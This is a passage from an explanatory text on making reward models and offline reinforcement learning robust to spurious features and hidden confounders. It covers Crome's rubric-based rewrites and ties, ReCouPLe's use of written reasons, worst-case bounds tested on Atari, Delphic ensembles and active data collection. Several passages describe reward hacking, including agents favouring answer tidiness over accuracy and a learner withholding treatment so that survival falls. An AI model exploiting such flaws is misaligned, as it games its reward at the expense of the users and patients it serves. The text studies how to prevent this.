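People often know that a feature should not matter, and they can put that knowledge into the training data instead of relying on a fitted prediction, as reward residualisation does. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that gets this knowledge from a language model. The model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and Crome treats the better version as the preferred one.

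Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair counts as a tie however much the two differ in length or style. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their predicted rewards, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. Nobody has to name the spurious features in advance.

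The earlier example with accuracy and tidiness shows why ties help. Without them, the reward model puts a weight of 0.275 on measured accuracy and 0.652 on tidiness. If the developers add an equal number of answers to unrelated questions, all with the same true reward but with tidiness varying as much as before, the weights become 0.37 and 0.28. An agent with a fixed amount of effort would then work on accuracy. On ordinary answers, the squared correlation between predicted and true reward falls from 86% to 82%, so a held-out test would again favour the more exploitable model, which here is the one trained without ties.

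With a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, which also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5% but did better than Crome on the hard chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version that compares two answers directly. They made 23 kinds of change that should not affect a ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code, and Crome beat RRM on 21 of them. Versions trained with ties were more robust than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

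Srivastava and colleagues also analyse an idealised case in which each rewrite changes exactly one quality. The error in the learned reward then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Their proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature, but they note that it often does, as when a clearer answer is also longer. The ties partly make up for this because they include the rewritten answers, with all their accidental differences.

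The method is limited by the language model's judgement. If that model is wrong about what makes an answer good, the reward model will learn the same error from the rewritten pairs. Replacing Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma-3-27B reduced the gain on RewardBench from 6.6 to 4.5 points in the version that compares answers directly. The limit is more serious in medicine, because a language model can rewrite a patient's record to show a different dose but can't observe how that patient would have fared.

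### Asking people for their reasons

The study of written reasons mentioned earlier uses them to tell a reward model which feature explains a choice. Hwang and colleagues call their method ReCouPLe. A language model with fixed weights turns a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector $\psi$. A trainable encoder turns a robot's run into a vector $\varphi$, which the method splits into a part along the reason and a remainder:

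$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \varphi_{\perp} = \varphi - \varphi_{\parallel}.$$

The reward is the inner product of $\varphi$ with a vector for the task description, so it splits in the same way. Training makes the first part explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part to give both runs the same reward.

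In the main test, a simulated arm must handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks, and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the right run. These are the results for models that learned from images:

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
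|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks together, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks, reasons in a separate loss | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (stricter version) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Much of the improvement came from training on four tasks together, which include both large red cubes and large blue ones. This variety also matters for learning from the reasons, because the encoder has to learn from the data what "larger" looks like. If it were trained only on the picking task, it could satisfy every loss by associating the word with red. When the same reason explains choices in tasks with opposite colours, "larger" consistently matches size rather than colour.

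People did not have to give a reason for every choice. In a two-task version that used numerical measurements instead of images, accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap was 82% with reasons for every comparison and 78% with reasons for a quarter of them. A model trained only on that task, without reasons, scored 54%. Hwang and colleagues also used their reward models to label recorded runs, then trained offline agents on the labelled data. The agents generally succeeded more often in the colour-swapped tasks when the reward model had been trained with reasons.

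A program generated all the reasons, and they were always correct. Real people may leave out what influenced them or not know it. But written reasons can contain the confounder, which no training objective can supply. If a doctor notes that a patient got the drug because of severe illness, an analyst can adjust for severity even though the database lacks it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly recommend collecting reasons from chatbot users to learn about the goals behind their ratings.

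### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can supply the missing information, a learner can consider every environment that could have produced the records and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result. In the study that included the confounded Pong game, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the value of each action:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\underline{V}(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big) + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\underline{V}(s')\Big),$$

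where $\underline V(s')$ is the highest lower bound of any action in state $s'$. The first term covers the occasions when the behaviour policy took action $a$, so the records show what followed. On the other occasions, $a$ might have turned out differently for hidden reasons, so the second term assumes the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$ and the worst possible next state.

On the ward, half of the patients were treated and 54.2% of them survived, so treating everyone would save at least 0.5 × 0.542 = 27.1% of patients. If all the other patients would also have survived with treatment, the figure would be 77.1%, which is the upper limit. The range for withholding treatment is 42.5% to 92.5%. Each range contains the true survival rate, which is 71% with treatment and 65% without. Reward hacking still occurs despite these valid bounds, because the learner chooses the action with the higher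 guaranteed minimum. It therefore withholds treatment from everyone, and survival falls below what the clinicians achieved.

This can happen because the bound never exceeds the behaviour policy's value. With a single decision, that value is the sum of $P(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]$ over all actions. The bound for one action keeps that action's term and replaces the rewards in the others with the minimum possible reward. By induction, the same holds for longer sequences of decisions if the confounder is memoryless. The bound therefore cannot prove that a new policy improves on the doctors.

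The worst-case bound also weakens quickly as decisions accumulate. For a patient who goes through five crises without treatment, the guaranteed survival rate is 0.425⁵, or 1.4%, while the true rate is 12%.

Li and colleagues built the bound into deep Q-learning and tested it on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner could not see some areas that the demonstrator used. The table shows average scores for five of the games. For the last row, Li and colleagues scaled each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

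| Game | Demonstrator | Ordinary Q-learning from the demonstrator's play | Worst-case Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 282 | 980 |
| Mean of all 12 games, scaled | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The worst-case learner beat the demonstrator in seven games, which is far better than the bound guarantees. It played cautiously. In Boxing it defended one side of the ring, and in Gopher it waited near the centre until the gopher dug its way out, whereas the demonstrator tracked it underground.

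The test favoured this method. The learner kept collecting new play from the demonstrator, up to a million steps, so it was not limited to a fixed dataset. A player could also win the games without seeing the hidden areas. In Pong, for example, Li and colleagues note that the demonstrator did not need to watch the opponent or the score.

The comparison also does not show why ordinary Q-learning failed. Confounding may be the cause, but Q-learning can also overvalue actions that are rare in the data, even without confounding. The worst-case bound gives some protection against this, because it lowers an action's value in proportion to how seldom the demonstrator took it. Testing plain imitation or a pessimistic algorithm such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the main comparison included neither.

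The ranges are narrower if we assume a limit on the strength of the confounding, for example on $\Gamma$, the measure from the comparison of records with a trial. On the ward, the true value of 9 gives survival of 30% to 75% with treatment and 47% to 92% without. The records don't show which value is right, and if the hospital assumed one below about 3, the ranges would no longer overlap and the hospital would wrongly conclude from the analysis that withholding treatment was certainly better.

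### Penalising disagreement between explanations

Delphic offline learning is less extreme, because it doesn't plan for the single worst environment. Pace and colleagues train several models of the same records. Each one contains a hidden variable that stays fixed for a whole patient stay, along with its own account of how that variable affects the doctors' choices and the results. The models differ in the size of the hidden variable, their prior assumptions about it and their network design. Each gives its own estimate $Q_w(s,a)$ of an action's value under the new policy. The learner then trains towards

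$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_{\text{target}}$ is the usual target of an offline algorithm such as CQL, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Actions whose value depends heavily on the choice of explanation become less attractive.

Pace and colleagues report that this improved offline learning on a sepsis benchmark and on electronic health records. Results from a simulated benchmark are easier to interpret, because researchers can measure a policy's true return there but not from old health records.

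The penalty can change a decision only if the explanations differ more on one action than on another. In the ward example, they differ almost equally on both actions. If the learner considers only the two wards with identical records, the variance is 0.010 for withholding treatment and 0.007 for treating, while the ordinary target for treating is 0.308 lower. The penalty strength $\lambda$ would therefore have to exceed 100 before the learner chose treatment, and a penalty that strong would outweigh the survival rates themselves.

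The method also depends on which explanations the models learn. Similar networks may learn similar explanations and agree on a wrong value. Pace and colleagues do not try to cover every compatible environment, but a subset was enough to improve results in their experiments.

### Collecting data that breaks the correlation

New data can resolve ambiguities in the old records, and a small amount may be enough. The study of users' goals gives a rough idea of how much a small amount helps. When prompt and goal matched in 90% of the training examples instead of all of them, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases rose by 5.4 points, more than half of the 10.2 points it gained when the matching was random. The base model gained only 1.0 point from the change to 90%. Removing information therefore worked better once some of the examples showed which information to remove.

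It matters which examples the new data contains. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a reward that depended on an answer's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions. As the correlation between the two rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same source hardly changed, falling from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Only such conflicting pairs show how people weigh the two qualities. For normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, their share is

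$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

which is 14% at a correlation of 0.9. A developer who asked people about conflicting pairs only would get about seven times as many useful answers for the same effort.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of answers that differ in one feature and choosing the questions where the model is least certain, but they did not test this. In the example with accuracy and tidiness, assigning tidiness at random in about 13% of the training answers would be enough to give accuracy more weight than tidiness.

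Such *active sampling* can also choose among existing records, as Gupta and colleagues did. If no record separates the spurious signal from the reward, someone has to create cases that do. De Haan and colleagues did this in imitation learning by trying out policies that relied on different features or by asking the expert what to do. Tien and colleagues collected 50 rounds of new comparisons and found that more data is not enough by itself.

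The most informative experiment on the ward is the one whose result the possible explanations disagree about most. If the hospital only had to decide which of the two wards it was, withholding treatment from about 30 randomly chosen patients would give it an 80% chance of ruling out the false survival rate of 85%. Treating randomly chosen patients instead would take about 65 patients for the same chance of ruling out the false rate of 54.2%. In reality there are many other possibilities, and showing directly that the treatment works would still take a far larger trial.

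The hospital must also keep the new data separate from the old. If it added 25 randomly chosen untreated patients to the 500 already in the database, the estimated survival rate without treatment would fall only from 85% to 84%, and the learner would make the same choice as before.

Doctors can ethically randomise only between treatments they consider reasonable, which limits these experiments further. A trial would have to focus on a few decisions where the learned policy and the doctors differ and neither choice is clearly unsafe, such as when to start vasopressin.
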